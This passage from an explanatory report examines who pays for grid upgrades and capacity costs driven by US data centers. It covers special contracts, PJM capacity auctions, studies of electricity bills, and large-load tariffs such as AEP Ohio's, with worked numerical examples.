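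State laws differ widely. Kansas lets its regulator approve a special rate for reasons such as jobs and tax revenue, while Mississippi has removed its regulator's power to review contracts between utilities and data centers. Kentucky's commission has stricter guidelines, which allow discounts only when the utility has spare generating capacity, and for no more than five years or half the contract's length, whichever is shorter. The customer must pay more than the marginal cost (the extra cost of serving it) and must also cover any fixed costs of its service. The commission rejected a discount for a cryptocurrency company because it did not trust the utility's forecasts of market and transmission prices.

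The paper's clearest evidence of a deliberate cost shift comes from a lawsuit against Duke Energy. Internal documents showed that the utility had offered a large wholesale power buyer a new contract with a $325 million discount to keep it from moving to a rival power plant. Duke had planned to recover the money from its other customers. The case shows that a utility has had the motive and the means to shift costs in this way, but it did not involve a data center and does not show that data center contracts do the same.

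Martin and Peskoe acknowledge that a secret contract could also overcharge a data center to reduce other customers' rates. They consider this unlikely because a high price would drive the data center elsewhere. However, a company may accept a high price for an early connection if its finished building would otherwise stand idle for two years.

### Stranded costs

The most expensive outcome in the example, at $1,120 million, comes from building for a data center that never opens. The cost is lower if the data center opens but draws less power than planned. At 500 MW, for example, households pay about $1,018 million.

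The possibility that the project fails also changes the break-even calculation. With upgrades of $200 million a year, households pay the same $800 million a year as before if the data center comes, and $960 million, or $160 million more, if it does not. If the chance of cancellation is one in four, their expected cost is $840 million a year, so a project that would break even if the data center came leaves them worse off on average unless someone else bears the risk.

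Martin and Peskoe doubt that all the data centers in utilities' forecasts will open. Their reasons, which include duplicate applications and more efficient AI, also apply to the global forecasts. They add that high forecasts help utilities attract investors.

Utilities can protect other customers with contracts that require a minimum payment, but the protection depends on the wording. In December 2024 FERC approved an agreement for a data center served by AES in Ohio. The data center would pay for its own connection immediately, while AES would put the cost of the network upgrades into its general transmission rates. A separate state tariff was supposed to recover that cost from the data center, even if it never opened or used too little power. Ohio's consumer advocate called the protection "unacceptably ambiguous". FERC considered the objection premature and left it for later proceedings.

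### How the industry has replied

Lucas Fykes of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Utility Dive that the industry is committed to paying its full cost of service. He said Martin and Peskoe had overlooked a December 2024 report by Virginia's legislative audit commission, which found that data centers in the state were paying their full cost of service. Fykes added that state regulators have the expertise and procedures to keep rates fair.

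The same Virginia report concluded that growing demand from data centers would probably raise system costs for all customers, because the rate structure was not designed for such large additions for so few customers. Both findings can be true. In the $400 million case, the data center pays $233 million, its exact share under the allocation method. A regulator could fairly report that it pays its cost of service, even though households pay $133 million more than before.

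Utilities have told regulators that their contracts keep data center costs separate from other customers' bills. In *Electric Companies Stepping Up to Protect Customers Amid Data Center Buildout*, their trade association, EEI, claims more generally that they protect customers. Some data center companies object that the protections go too far. In an Indiana case that was mainly about power plants, Amazon complained that a proposed 20-year commitment would put nearly all the risk on data centers while the utility kept the profit. The complaint also applies to grid equipment, since utility shareholders earn a return partly for taking risks.

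Peskoe has stated his conclusion more firmly in the press than in the paper. "We're all paying for the energy costs of the world's wealthiest corporations," he said in Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at 'staggering' cost to consumers*. In the paper, he and Martin say they are skeptical of the utilities' assurances, which they describe as nearly impossible to check. They explain how costs could reach other customers but do not calculate a total. Finding out how much has shifted requires studies of actual bills, and confidential contracts make those studies harder.

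### Should a newcomer pay the added cost or the average?

Part of the disagreement would remain even if every contract were public. Regulators normally charge all customers in a class the same average price, whenever they joined. The alternative is to charge a newcomer the cost it adds. In the example, the two principles give these results:

| Yearly cost of upgrades | Data center pays the average: its bill / households' bill | Data center pays the added cost: its bill / households' bill |
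|---|---|---|
| None | $167 million / $667 million | $0 / $800 million |
| $200 million | $200 million / $800 million | $200 million / $800 million |
| $400 million | $233 million / $933 million | $400 million / $800 million |

Charging a data center the cost it adds to the grid leaves existing customers' charges unchanged. Unlike average pricing, it also gives the developer a reason to choose a site where the grid has spare capacity. But the added cost is hard to measure because it depends on the period considered. A data center that fits into spare capacity adds almost nothing in the short run, but over twenty years it may use up capacity that the utility then has to replace. Martin and Peskoe point out that a utility can shift costs by using one definition of cost in a rate case and another in a contract case.

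The argument for average pricing is that a customer's rate should not depend on when they connected. A new house on an old street pays the same rate as its neighbors, even if its connection overloads the transformer. The older houses contributed to the overload just as much, and any one of them could have relieved it by using less power. Utilities have financed decades of growth this way, with existing customers helping to pay for new ones, who later helped to pay for others.

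Consumer advocates tend to favor added-cost pricing when upgrades are expensive, and large customers when there is spare capacity. A regulator could charge newcomers whichever amount is higher. Existing customers could then only gain. But a data center that needed no upgrades would pay $167 million for capacity that cost nothing to provide, and one that needed many upgrades would pay more per megawatt than its neighbors.

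A dispute over data centers next to nuclear plants was about the same question. Exelon, a grid company, estimated that one such data center would shift $58 million to $140 million of grid charges to other customers if it paid nothing for delivery. Martin and Peskoe report that Constellation and other plant owners called this a "phantom" shift, arguing that other customers' rates would not rise and that they would only miss a reduction. In the example where the data center needs no upgrades, that reduction is from $800 million to $667 million. Whether households lose anything depends on whether they had a right to the reduction. If the data center does rely on the shared grid, as Exelon maintained, it is hard to see why it alone should pay nothing.

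### Why single out data centers?

Most US states forbid utilities to discriminate unduly between customers, so a utility that wants special terms for data centers has to show that they differ from other customers. The utility AEP Ohio proposed a separate class for data centers, citing their unusual size, their uncertain future power use and the small number of jobs they create. Data center companies replied that serving them cost no more than serving any other large customer that runs around the clock.

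In a similar case in August 2024, FERC rejected a utility's plan to require longer commitments and higher upfront payments from cryptocurrency companies. The utility argued that these companies could easily move away and leave equipment stranded, but FERC found it had not shown that they posed a greater risk than other customers of similar size. A data center full of expensive equipment is probably harder to move than a cryptocurrency mine, though its owner can still cancel before it opens or use less power than planned.

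Martin and Peskoe also argue that data centers are identifiable and can afford to pay, unlike the many scattered homes and shops that used to account for growth. Being identifiable matters because it lets a regulator trace an upgrade to the customer that needed it. Neither the ability to pay nor the number of jobs has any bearing on who caused a cost, although a state may care about jobs for other reasons.

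A project's size and risk of cancellation affect other customers' charges, but a steel mill or a hydrogen plant can be just as large and as likely to be canceled. The Texas commission asked in July whether it could lawfully treat computing loads separately. NRG had suggested a subclass for all customers above 75 MW, and Martin and Peskoe likewise say that a size threshold could avoid claims of discrimination while in practice applying mainly to data centers. A size threshold fits the break-even rule, which depends on how many megawatts a customer adds and what they cost to serve, not on how the customer uses the power.

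## What studies find about data centers and electricity bills

Between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted US electricity prices tended to fall in the states where demand grew most. In the PJM region, however, the independent market monitor estimates that data centers have added billions of dollars a year to the cost of power since June 2025. The two findings cover different years and different parts of the bill. There is less evidence on grid charges alone.

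### Prices in states where demand grew

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, has studied past electricity prices, partly with the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy. The US Department of Energy funded the work. In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared prices across states and examined possible causes of price trends, including customer demand, natural gas, solar and wind power, storms and wildfires.

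From 2019 to 2024, electricity prices fell after inflation in the states where demand grew most and generally rose in states where demand shrank, according to a summary of the laboratory's findings by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. The pattern held up in a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. This pattern fits the break-even rule, since a grid with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more sales.

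The consultancy E3, which has also studied data centers' electricity rates for Amazon, reports a similar pattern in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026). Texas and Virginia had the largest increases in demand, mostly from data centers, and the smallest increases in rates. California and New York had the largest price increases, although demand there fell. E3 finds no clear relationship between growing demand and rising rates.

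E3 also cites analyses in which data centers pay more than it costs to serve them, leaving a surplus that could lower other customers' rates. Whether there is a surplus depends on which costs the analyst counts, especially on whether those costs include network upgrades.

None of this proves that data centers lowered prices. Developers look for cheap power and spare grid capacity, so low prices may have attracted the demand. High prices can also reduce demand by driving factories away or leading households to install solar panels. The comparison also covers all growth in demand, including from new factories and homes.

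Ryan Wiser, the lead author, does not treat the result as a forecast. His December 2025 presentation, *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, is subtitled "It could go either way: it's not preordained!" John Bistline of EPRI, a research institute that works with the electricity industry, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing economic theory, price studies and models. In *Win-Win Watts*, he answers "sometimes yes" to whether new demand can lower average prices.

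### Virginia's projection to 2040

A December 2024 report by JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, found that data centers were paying their full cost of service at the time. It also projected that by 2040 a typical household served by Dominion, the state's largest utility, could pay $14 to $37 more a month for generation and transmission, before inflation. For a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month, that is 1.4 to 3.7 cents per kWh.

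E3 did the modeling for the state-funded study, so it has worked for both a legislature and a data center company. The range is wide because demand and construction are hard to predict 16 years ahead. The projection also combines generation with transmission, so it isn't an estimate of grid charges alone.

Two years later, it is too early to say whether the projection was right. Virginia's rate increases have been among the smallest in the country, according to E3's comparison, and its regulator has since created a separate customer class for very large users. But wholesale power costs in PJM, which includes Virginia, have risen much faster than one would expect from the state's past rates. Dominion owns power plants, which protects its customers from part of that increase.

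### Connection costs in seven PJM states

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a nonprofit that campaigns for clean energy, has tried to count grid costs directly. Utilities give PJM short descriptions of the local transmission projects they plan. UCS used these to identify projects that connect data centers, then traced each one to its costs in the regional transmission plan.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs* (2025) puts the total cost of data center connection projects approved in 2024 at $4.3 billion across Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Virginia and West Virginia. The group's *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills* explains that many connections cost between $25 million and $100 million each and often include transformers on the data center's own property. Texas officials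 would call this equipment the driveway, and it is the part of the grid easiest to trace to one customer. In these seven states, all customers pay for it through transmission charges.

The $4.3 billion is the price of equipment that customers repay over decades, so the brief behind the release is misleading when it describes the sum as costs that utilities "passed" on to customers in 2024 alone. Under the assumptions used earlier for a $100 million substation, customers would pay about $610 million in the first year. PJM's customers paid $8.0 billion for transmission in the first half of 2026, so $610 million is roughly 4 percent of a year's total at that rate. If utilities approved the same amount every year for ten years, the yearly charge would reach about $5.5 billion.

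The count also leaves out the transmission charges that data centers pay like other customers, which cover part of their connections and part of the older grid. To find the net effect on households, UCS would have needed to know how much power each data center draws at the peak and how each utility divides its costs.

E&E News' *Data center boom sparks sticker shock for PJM ratepayers* notes that the total is based on the limited information that transmission owners gave PJM. The total may be too low if utilities didn't say that a project was for a data center, or too high if they mentioned a data center in describing a project that other customers also need.

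UCS counted only local projects. Maryland's advocate for household customers estimates that the larger regional lines will cost the state's customers an extra $1.6 billion, according to Energy Connects' *AI Push to Add $1.6 Billion to Maryland Power Bills, State Says*. The advocate made the estimate for a complaint to FERC, so it is one side's figure in a dispute over who benefits from the lines.

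### How PJM's capacity market works

The largest estimates of what data centers cost other customers come from PJM's capacity market, whose auctions work as follows:

1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a delivery year, which runs from 1 June to 31 May. It normally does this three years ahead, but recent auctions have taken place closer to the delivery year.
2. It adds a reserve large enough that the region should run short of power only once in ten years.
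3. Power plant owners offer capacity at a price per megawatt per day. PJM counts only the output it expects from a plant when the system is under the most strain. Customers can also offer to reduce their demand.
4. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and stops when it has enough. Every accepted plant receives the same price, which the last megawatts accepted largely determine.
5. PJM bills the companies that supply electricity to customers, and those companies pass on the cost.

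Because every plant receives the same price, a small increase in demand can be very expensive. Suppose plants offer 130,000 MW at $50 per megawatt-day and the next 10,000 MW at $270. If PJM needs 130,000 MW, customers pay $2.4 billion a year. If new data centers raise the need to 135,000 MW, the price for all capacity rises to $270 and the total to $13.3 billion. The data centers pay about $0.5 billion for their own 5,000 MW. Existing customers pay $10.4 billion more than before for the same power plants.

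Grid charges work differently. When a utility builds an expensive substation, customers pay for it, and the cost of the older ones stays the same.

PJM's actual prices have risen about as sharply as in the example. The prices in the table come from PJM (2026) and Joint Consumer Advocates (2026), a group of state consumer offices. The estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

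| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Data center demand in the forecast | Charges attributed to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 7,927 MW | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 11,993 MW | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 17,071 MW | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 21,470 MW | $6.3 billion |

PJM held the latest auction in July 2026. The price reached the cap that FERC had approved, but PJM still bought 6,831 MW less than it needed to meet its reliability standard. Only 525 MW came from new plants and expansions of existing ones. PJM planned a special auction to fill part of the gap. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that PJM delayed that auction after FERC approved only part of the plan and raised concerns about who would pay.

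### How much of the capacity cost is due to data centers?

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) estimates what the capacity auctions would have cost without existing and forecast data centers, and attributes the difference to them. For 2028/29, the estimated difference is $6.3 billion out of $16.4 billion, or 38 percent. Over the last four auctions, it is $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of all capacity charges.

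Percentages in news reports can differ depending on whether the added charges are compared with the total with or without data centers. In a filing about the 2026/27 auction, Monitoring Analytics (2025) calculated that data centers had increased charges by $7.3 billion, or 82 percent. That increase is about 45 percent of the final total.

Forecast data center demand nearly tripled over the four auctions, yet the charges attributed to it fell by a third, probably mainly because of the price cap. Once the price reaches the cap, more demand can't raise it and instead leaves PJM short of capacity. The monitor estimates that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion in its first two auctions, according to Utility Dive. The lower charges therefore don't mean that data centers strain the power supply less.

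Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Industrial Info Resources that the $6.3 billion is "not something the data centers are actually paying themselves". That seems too strong, because data centers also buy capacity. If they all open and pay the market price, their 21,470 MW at $325 per MW per day would cost them about $2.5 billion a year, leaving other customers to pay less than $4 billion of the $6.3 billion. PJM adds that the $16.4 billion overstates what customers will pay, because some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts at other prices.

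The monitor attributed $6.5 billion in the December 2025 auction to data centers, and $6.2 billion of that was for data centers that developers had not yet built, Utility Dive reports. If they never open, other customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed. That loss would be limited to one delivery year, whereas customers can keep paying for an unneeded substation for 40 years.

PJM's demand forecast may be too high. The grid company Exelon cut its list of "high probability" projects from 18 GW at the end of 2025 to 11 GW in July 2026. Maryland's consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, cites the cut in a letter to PJM, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026). PJM usually finishes its new forecast in February, two months after the December auction, so it could buy capacity for demand that the new forecast no longer includes.

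Howland reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026) that the monitor has joined state advocates in calling for PJM to delay its capacity auction. Maryland's advocate and four others have since asked FERC to postpone the auction, which PJM plans to hold on 9 December 2026. PJM opposes a delay, arguing that the price cap already protects customers and that a postponement would be disruptive, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

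### Other explanations for the capacity price

E3 lists data centers as one of several causes of higher capacity prices, along with power plant retirements and changes to the market's design. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI and energy, puts more of the blame on PJM. Its analysts spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that errors in the model will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

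The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) cites a May 2026 report in which PJM itself concluded that the current market cannot secure enough power, now or in the future. One reason is that the auction guarantees a price for only one year, while a new power plant takes decades to pay for.

These explanations are compatible. In the example with 135,000 MW of demand, the price would return to $50 if the data centers left or if PJM had 5,000 MW more cheap supply, whether from plants that had stayed open or from a model that gave existing plants more credit. An analyst could therefore correctly attribute the whole increase to either the data centers or the shortage of cheap supply.

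For the same reason, the monitor's $29.4 billion and SemiAnalysis's $12 billion may partly overlap. The monitor's figure is narrower because it is based on what customers would have paid without the data centers but with the same power plants and rules. Over a longer period, owners would probably have closed more plants without data centers to supply, and prices would have risen somewhat anyway.

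### Capacity charges are a generation cost

Rules about grid charges do not affect capacity charges, which pay for power plants. Even if a state made data centers pay for every line and substation they need, households would still pay the higher capacity price.

The monitor's figures for the first half of each year show that generation costs have risen more than transmission costs. The figures are wholesale costs per megawatt-hour, averaged across PJM.

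| Part of the wholesale cost | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (the power itself) | $49.21 | $72.68 | $23.47 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | $13.22 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | $1.06 |
| Other services and administration | $1.73 | $2.32 | $0.59 |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 | $38.34 |

If a household used 900 kWh a month and its supplier passed on these averages unchanged, its bill would rise by about $12 a month for capacity and about $1 for transmission. Transmission accounted for only 3 percent of the total increase, and some of that would have happened without data centers.

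Monitoring Analytics estimates that data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour through the capacity market in the first half of 2026, which would be $10 a month for the same household. With July included, the estimate was $10.48, or 9 percent of the wholesale price, according to Utility Dive (2026). The estimate excludes any effect on energy and transmission costs, which Bowring says data centers have also raised.

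Actual bills differ from these averages. A supplier that bought power under a long contract may not pass on an increase until the contract ends, and state regulators decide how utilities divide capacity costs among their customers. The wholesale figures also leave out distribution, which makes up a quarter of the Pepco bill described earlier, so a utility's spending on local lines doesn't affect the monitor's numbers.

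### Why the studies seem to conflict

The studies measure different things, and some of their totals are not comparable.

| Source | What it measures | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser and colleagues | Average retail price, including generation and grid | 2019–2024 | Prices tended to fall where demand grew |
| Virginia's audit commission | Household costs for generation and transmission | Up to 2040 | $14 to $37 more a month |
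| Union of Concerned Scientists | Purchase price of data center connections | Projects approved in 2024 | $4.3 billion |
| Monitoring Analytics | Capacity charges for all customers | June 2025–May 2029 | $29.4 billion due to data centers |

The Berkeley Lab study found that electricity prices fell in states where demand grew, but its data end in 2024, before PJM's capacity price rose more than ninefold on 1 June 2025. The finding may be correct for those years and still be a poor guide to bills in PJM today.

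The amount of spare capacity has also changed. PJM has failed to buy enough capacity in two auctions in a row, so past growth is a poor guide to what the next data center will cost there. Other regions may still have room, and parts of the grid within PJM may too, even when power plants are scarce.

Average prices can also hide changes in household prices. Suppose a state sells half its electricity to households at 17.30 cents per kWh and half to industry at 8.62 cents, the US averages for 2025. The overall average is 12.96 cents. If data centers increase total sales by 20 percent and pay the industrial price, the average falls to 12.24 cents, although nobody's price has changed. If household prices then rose by 10 percent, to about 19 cents, the state's average would be the same as before the data centers arrived.

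A study of household prices would avoid that problem but would still combine generation charges with grid charges. A researcher would need to isolate grid charges by comparing the network charges of similar utilities with and without new data centers, before and after each utility's rate case. Confidential contracts make this difficult, as does the delay between construction and the rate case in which customers start to pay.

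The totals from UCS and the monitor are especially easy to add together by mistake. The UCS press release lists its $4.3 billion beside $9.3 billion in other data center costs, a figure that matches the monitor's capacity estimate for 2025/26. The sum, $13.6 billion, would combine the purchase price of equipment that lasts for decades with a single year's charge for power plants.

### Other causes of rising bills

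Energy, the power itself, accounted for 61 percent of the increase in PJM's wholesale costs in the first half of 2026. Much of that came from January, when energy cost $155 per megawatt-hour, compared with $40 in March. January accounted for a third of the half-year's wholesale costs. Midwinter spikes usually occur when cold weather raises demand for electricity while homes and power plants compete for gas.

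Fuel and related supplies were already the largest part of the increase the year before, when the average energy price in PJM rose from $33.74 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to $50.73 in 2025, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*. The next largest part was the cost of transmission constraints. When a line is full, PJM has to run a more expensive plant on the far side of it, so a shortage of grid capacity can raise the generation part of a bill.

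The IEA linked the 2026 gas price shock to higher generation costs in many regions, but the effect has varied. In PJM, energy cost between $40 and $48 per megawatt-hour in each month from March to June, slightly less than the average for the first half of 2025. Regions that import gas by ship are more exposed to a closed strait than PJM, which has large gas fields nearby.

Data centers may be responsible for part of the 48 percent increase in energy costs, since PJM has to run more expensive plants when demand rises. Average demand in PJM rose only 2 to 3 percent in the first half of 2026, but when supplies are tight, a small increase in demand can raise prices a lot.

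Replacing old grid equipment can raise bills even where demand is flat. Once customers have fully paid for a substation, it costs them little more than its upkeep, about $2 million a year in the earlier example. If the utility replaces it with a new one for $100 million, the yearly charge rises to about $14 million.

Storms and wildfires add costs that depend heavily on location. Utilities must repair lines quickly after a storm and often recover the cost through a separate charge, as on the New York bill described earlier. Where wildfires are a risk, utilities spend more on trimming trees, insulating or burying lines, and insurance. In 2024, about three-quarters of people in the 48 adjoining states lived where electricity averaged less than 15 cents per kWh, but Wiser found much higher prices in California and the Northeast.

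California's experience suggests that data centers alone don't explain rising electricity prices. Prices there rose more than in almost any other state while demand fell, so utilities had to recover growing costs from shrinking sales.

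## Special tariffs for very large customers in US states

Many US utilities now serve data centers under a large-load tariff, a published schedule of prices and conditions for very large customers. These customers usually have to pay for a certain amount of grid capacity for years, whether or not they use it.

The Smart Electric Power Alliance, an industry nonprofit, and a center at North Carolina State University keep a public database of these tariffs. At the end of March 2026, it listed 77 tariffs in 36 states. Of these, 51 were approved and 26 were proposed, according to Lindemann and Haynes's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*. Utility Dive reports that regulators approved 29 in 2025, compared with 14 from 2018 to 2024.

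Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had tracked 264 filings by 17 August 2026 (Martucci, 2026, *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*). One tariff can involve several filings, so this count does not show that the number of tariffs more than tripled in five months.

### The parts of a large-load tariff

Most of the tariffs combine the same few parts, each of which covers a different risk. CoBank, a bank that lends to rural utilities, describes this combination as a repeatable blueprint in *The state of large load rate design*.

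| Part | What it does | Risk it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Applies the terms only to customers above a certain size | One customer is big enough to affect everyone else's charges |
| Contract length | Commits the customer for a number of years | The customer leaves while the utility is still recovering the cost of its equipment |
| Minimum demand charge | Bills for a fixed share of the contracted power | The data center opens but draws less than planned |
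| Collateral | Gives the utility cash or a guarantee to draw on | The customer goes bankrupt or refuses to pay |
| Exit fee | Sets a price for ending the contract early | The customer closes or moves away |
| Separate customer class | Lets the regulator calculate the cost of serving these customers | Their costs get mixed into other customers' rates |

The provisions of these tariffs depend on one another. Developers often set up a separate company for each data center, and if that company fails, an exit fee is worth little without collateral. A size threshold also needs a rule against splitting one project into several smaller ones.

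Many tariffs include a load ramp, a schedule that lets the contracted power rise over the first few years as the customer installs its computers. E3 (2026) studied what data centers pay under such tariffs and found that designs vary so widely that costs are difficult to compare between utilities.

### A data center that draws less than it reserved

Suppose a data center contracts for 500 MW, its network charge is $10 per kilowatt a month, and the tariff has an 85 percent minimum. The utility then bills it for at least 425 MW, or $4.25 million a month.

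| Power drawn | Monthly charge without a minimum | Monthly charge with an 85% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | $5.00 million | $5.00 million |
| 425 MW | $4.25 million | $4.25 million |
| 200 MW | $2.00 million | $4.25 million |
| None | $0 | $4.25 million |

At 200 MW, the minimum brings in an extra $2.25 million a month, or $27 million a year. If the utility built $300 million of equipment for the data center, the first-year cost would be about $43 million, using the earlier assumptions for a substation. With the minimum, the utility would collect $51 million a year, enough to cover that cost. Without it, the utility would collect $24 million, and other customers would have to make up the remaining $19 million.

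The minimum has no effect on a data center that uses what it reserved. It gives developers a reason to reserve only what they expect to need, which makes the utility's plans more accurate.

### Speculative and duplicate connection requests

A developer can request a grid connection before it has land, financing or a tenant. A request costs little, and an early place in the queue is valuable if the project goes ahead. Developers also apply to several utilities for the same data center and build wherever they can connect first. If a developer applies to five utilities for one 500 MW data center, their queues together show 2,500 MW, of which at least 2,000 MW will never be built.

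No utility can tell from its own list of applicants that the same project has also applied to four others. If all five planned for the project, four would build equipment it would never use. Even if they didn't build, their engineers would spend time studying the project while other applicants waited.

Forecasters deal with the problem by discounting the requests. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (2026) describes the usual factors: the probability that a project comes online, the share of its requested power that it will draw, the time it takes to reach full power, and the average delay. If a utility has 10,000 MW of requests, expects 40 percent to open, and expects those projects to draw 75 percent of the power they requested, it should plan for 3,000 MW. A small error in either percentage changes the forecast by hundreds of megawatts.

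Utilities can also make applicants show that they are serious by requiring proof that they control the site, a fee for the engineering study, or a deposit. Suppose each of the five utilities wanted $50,000 per megawatt. The developer would have to deposit $25 million with each one, and if the deposits were non-refundable, it would lose $100 million on the four sites it didn't use. If they were refundable, its only cost would be financing, about $2 million per site for a year at 8 percent interest. Refundable deposits therefore deter fewer duplicate applications, but a large non-refundable deposit can stop a serious developer that has less cash than its rivals.

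### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped signing new agreements with data centers in central Ohio in March 2023 to study whether its grid could serve them, according to Power Magazine. In May 2024 it proposed a tariff for data centers.

Two groups then proposed rival settlements to Ohio's utility regulator. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google, the Data Center Coalition and a manufacturers' group as supporters of one. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart supported the other. News From The States reports that the technology companies' version would have applied to all energy-intensive customers above 50 MW, with lower minimum payments and an easier exit. The commission chose AEP Ohio's version in July 2025.

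AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets out the terms, which apply to new data centers and expansions of 25 MW or more:

- The contract lasts for a load ramp of up to four years plus eight more years.
- The contracted power must be at least 50 percent of the full amount in the first year, rising to 90 percent in the fourth.
- The minimum demand charge covers up to 85 percent of the contracted power.
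- Customers must provide collateral equal to half of their minimum charges over the whole contract, unless they have strong credit ratings and a lot of cash.
- After the fifth year following the ramp, a customer can leave by paying 36 months of minimum charges.
- Affiliated sites count as one customer when AEP Ohio calculates the minimum.

The minimum rises with the customer's size, from about 60 percent just above the threshold to 85 percent at roughly 117 MW. AEP Ohio's earlier tariff had a minimum of 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys.

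For the 500 MW data center in the example, with a four-year ramp, the minimum charges over 12 years come to about $553 million, so the collateral would be about $277 million. The exit fee would be $153 million. A customer can leave after year nine at the earliest, when three years of the contract remain, so it would still pay the minimum for all 12 years.

The collateral rule exempts a customer only if it has the required credit ratings and more than ten times the collateral in cash, which is about $2.8 billion in this example. The largest technology companies can probably meet that test. A developer that builds for them can use its sponsor's finances only if the sponsor also signs the contract, which makes the sponsor liable too.

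The tariff also covers the period before the data center opens. If a customer cancels, or delays by more than 12 months, it must reimburse AEP Ohio for everything the utility has spent on construction for the project. A customer that reserved too much can ask to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity to another data center, but neither side may take payment for it beyond specified costs, which removes the incentive to reserve grid capacity for resale.

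### How AEP Ohio's list of requests shrank

Before the tariff, 50 customers had asked AEP Ohio for 30,000 MW, roughly three times New York City's peak demand (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (Marietta Times, 2026) gives the later figures.

| Stage | Data center demand |
|---|---|
| Requests before the tariff | About 30,000 MW |
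| Developers paid for an engineering study | About 13,000 MW |
| Developers signed contracts | 5,642 MW |

More than half of the requested power dropped out at a stage that cost applicants very little. AEP Ohio charges at most $100,000 for a study, or 20 cents per kilowatt for a 500 MW project. Applicants also had to show that they owned, leased or had an option on the land, so some probably dropped out because they had no site. More than half of the remaining power dropped out when AEP Ohio presented contracts that required long-term payments.

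AEP Ohio says the tariff worked as intended. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association counters that the 30,000 MW figure was meant for the press and never used for planning, and that AEP Ohio has not reduced the forecast it gives PJM.

The fall in requests doesn't show how many of the missing projects were speculative. Some developers may have had real plans and taken them to a utility with easier terms. American Electric Power, the parent company, doubled its contracted new demand across all its states to 56,000 MW in about four months, including about 36,000 MW in Texas, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* (2026). This growth is consistent with developers moving but doesn't prove that they did, since Texas was attracting data centers anyway.

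The tariff also covers less than a third of the data center demand that AEP Ohio has contracted to serve. The utility had signed contracts for 12,219 MW before the tariff took effect, and those customers are exempt for now. AEP Ohio expects the old and new contracts to total almost 18,000 MW by 2035, compared with a recent peak demand of between 8,000 and 10,500 MW for all its customers.

### The dispute over the Ohio tariff

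The manufacturers appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court in November 2025. They mainly argue that the tariff unfairly discriminates against customers that use a lot of power (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff*, 2025). They fear that a utility could single out another industry next. They also argue that the commission relied on a forecast without evidence.

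The commission had already answered the discrimination argument in its order. EPRI quotes the commission's conclusion that data centers bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other customers do not. If demand for AI fell, many data centers could cut back at the same time, whereas a steel mill and a food plant are less likely to fail together. This shared risk is a better reason for separate treatment than size alone, but its strength depends on how likely data centers are to cut back together.

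AEP said it was "confused" that the manufacturers would appeal a ruling that protects them from data center costs, according to Mahoning Matters. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, defended the tariff in a March 2026 brief to the court (Scioto Post, *Battle at the Supreme Court*, 2026). Its *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) says the technology companies' alternative would have put more costs on household bills.

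Another of the manufacturers' objections concerns the utility's profits. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) points out that AEP told investors contractual minimums were raising its revenue. The manufacturers' expert testified that the tariff could create billions of dollars in new costs for customers. Minimum payments help other customers if the regulator counts them when it next sets rates. Until then, the utility may keep some of the extra money.

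Manufacturers also say that AEP Ohio's forecast is still at least 3,300 MW too high because the utility treats the 85 percent minimum as guaranteed demand, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. A contract guarantees a payment, but the customer may draw less power than it pays for. The extra 3,300 MW probably did not change the cost of PJM's July 2026 capacity auction, because even without it PJM would have been short of capacity and the price would have reached the cap.

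Ohio has since added to its rules. In April 2026 the commission approved a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). Most data centers choose their own power supplier but can return to the utility's default service, and a sudden return could force the utility to buy expensive power for everyone on that service. In August the commission required data centers to give 180 days' notice, after which AEP Ohio will buy their power separately and charge them the full cost, according to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO sets process to protect AEP Ohio customers* (2026).

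### Virginia's customer class for large users

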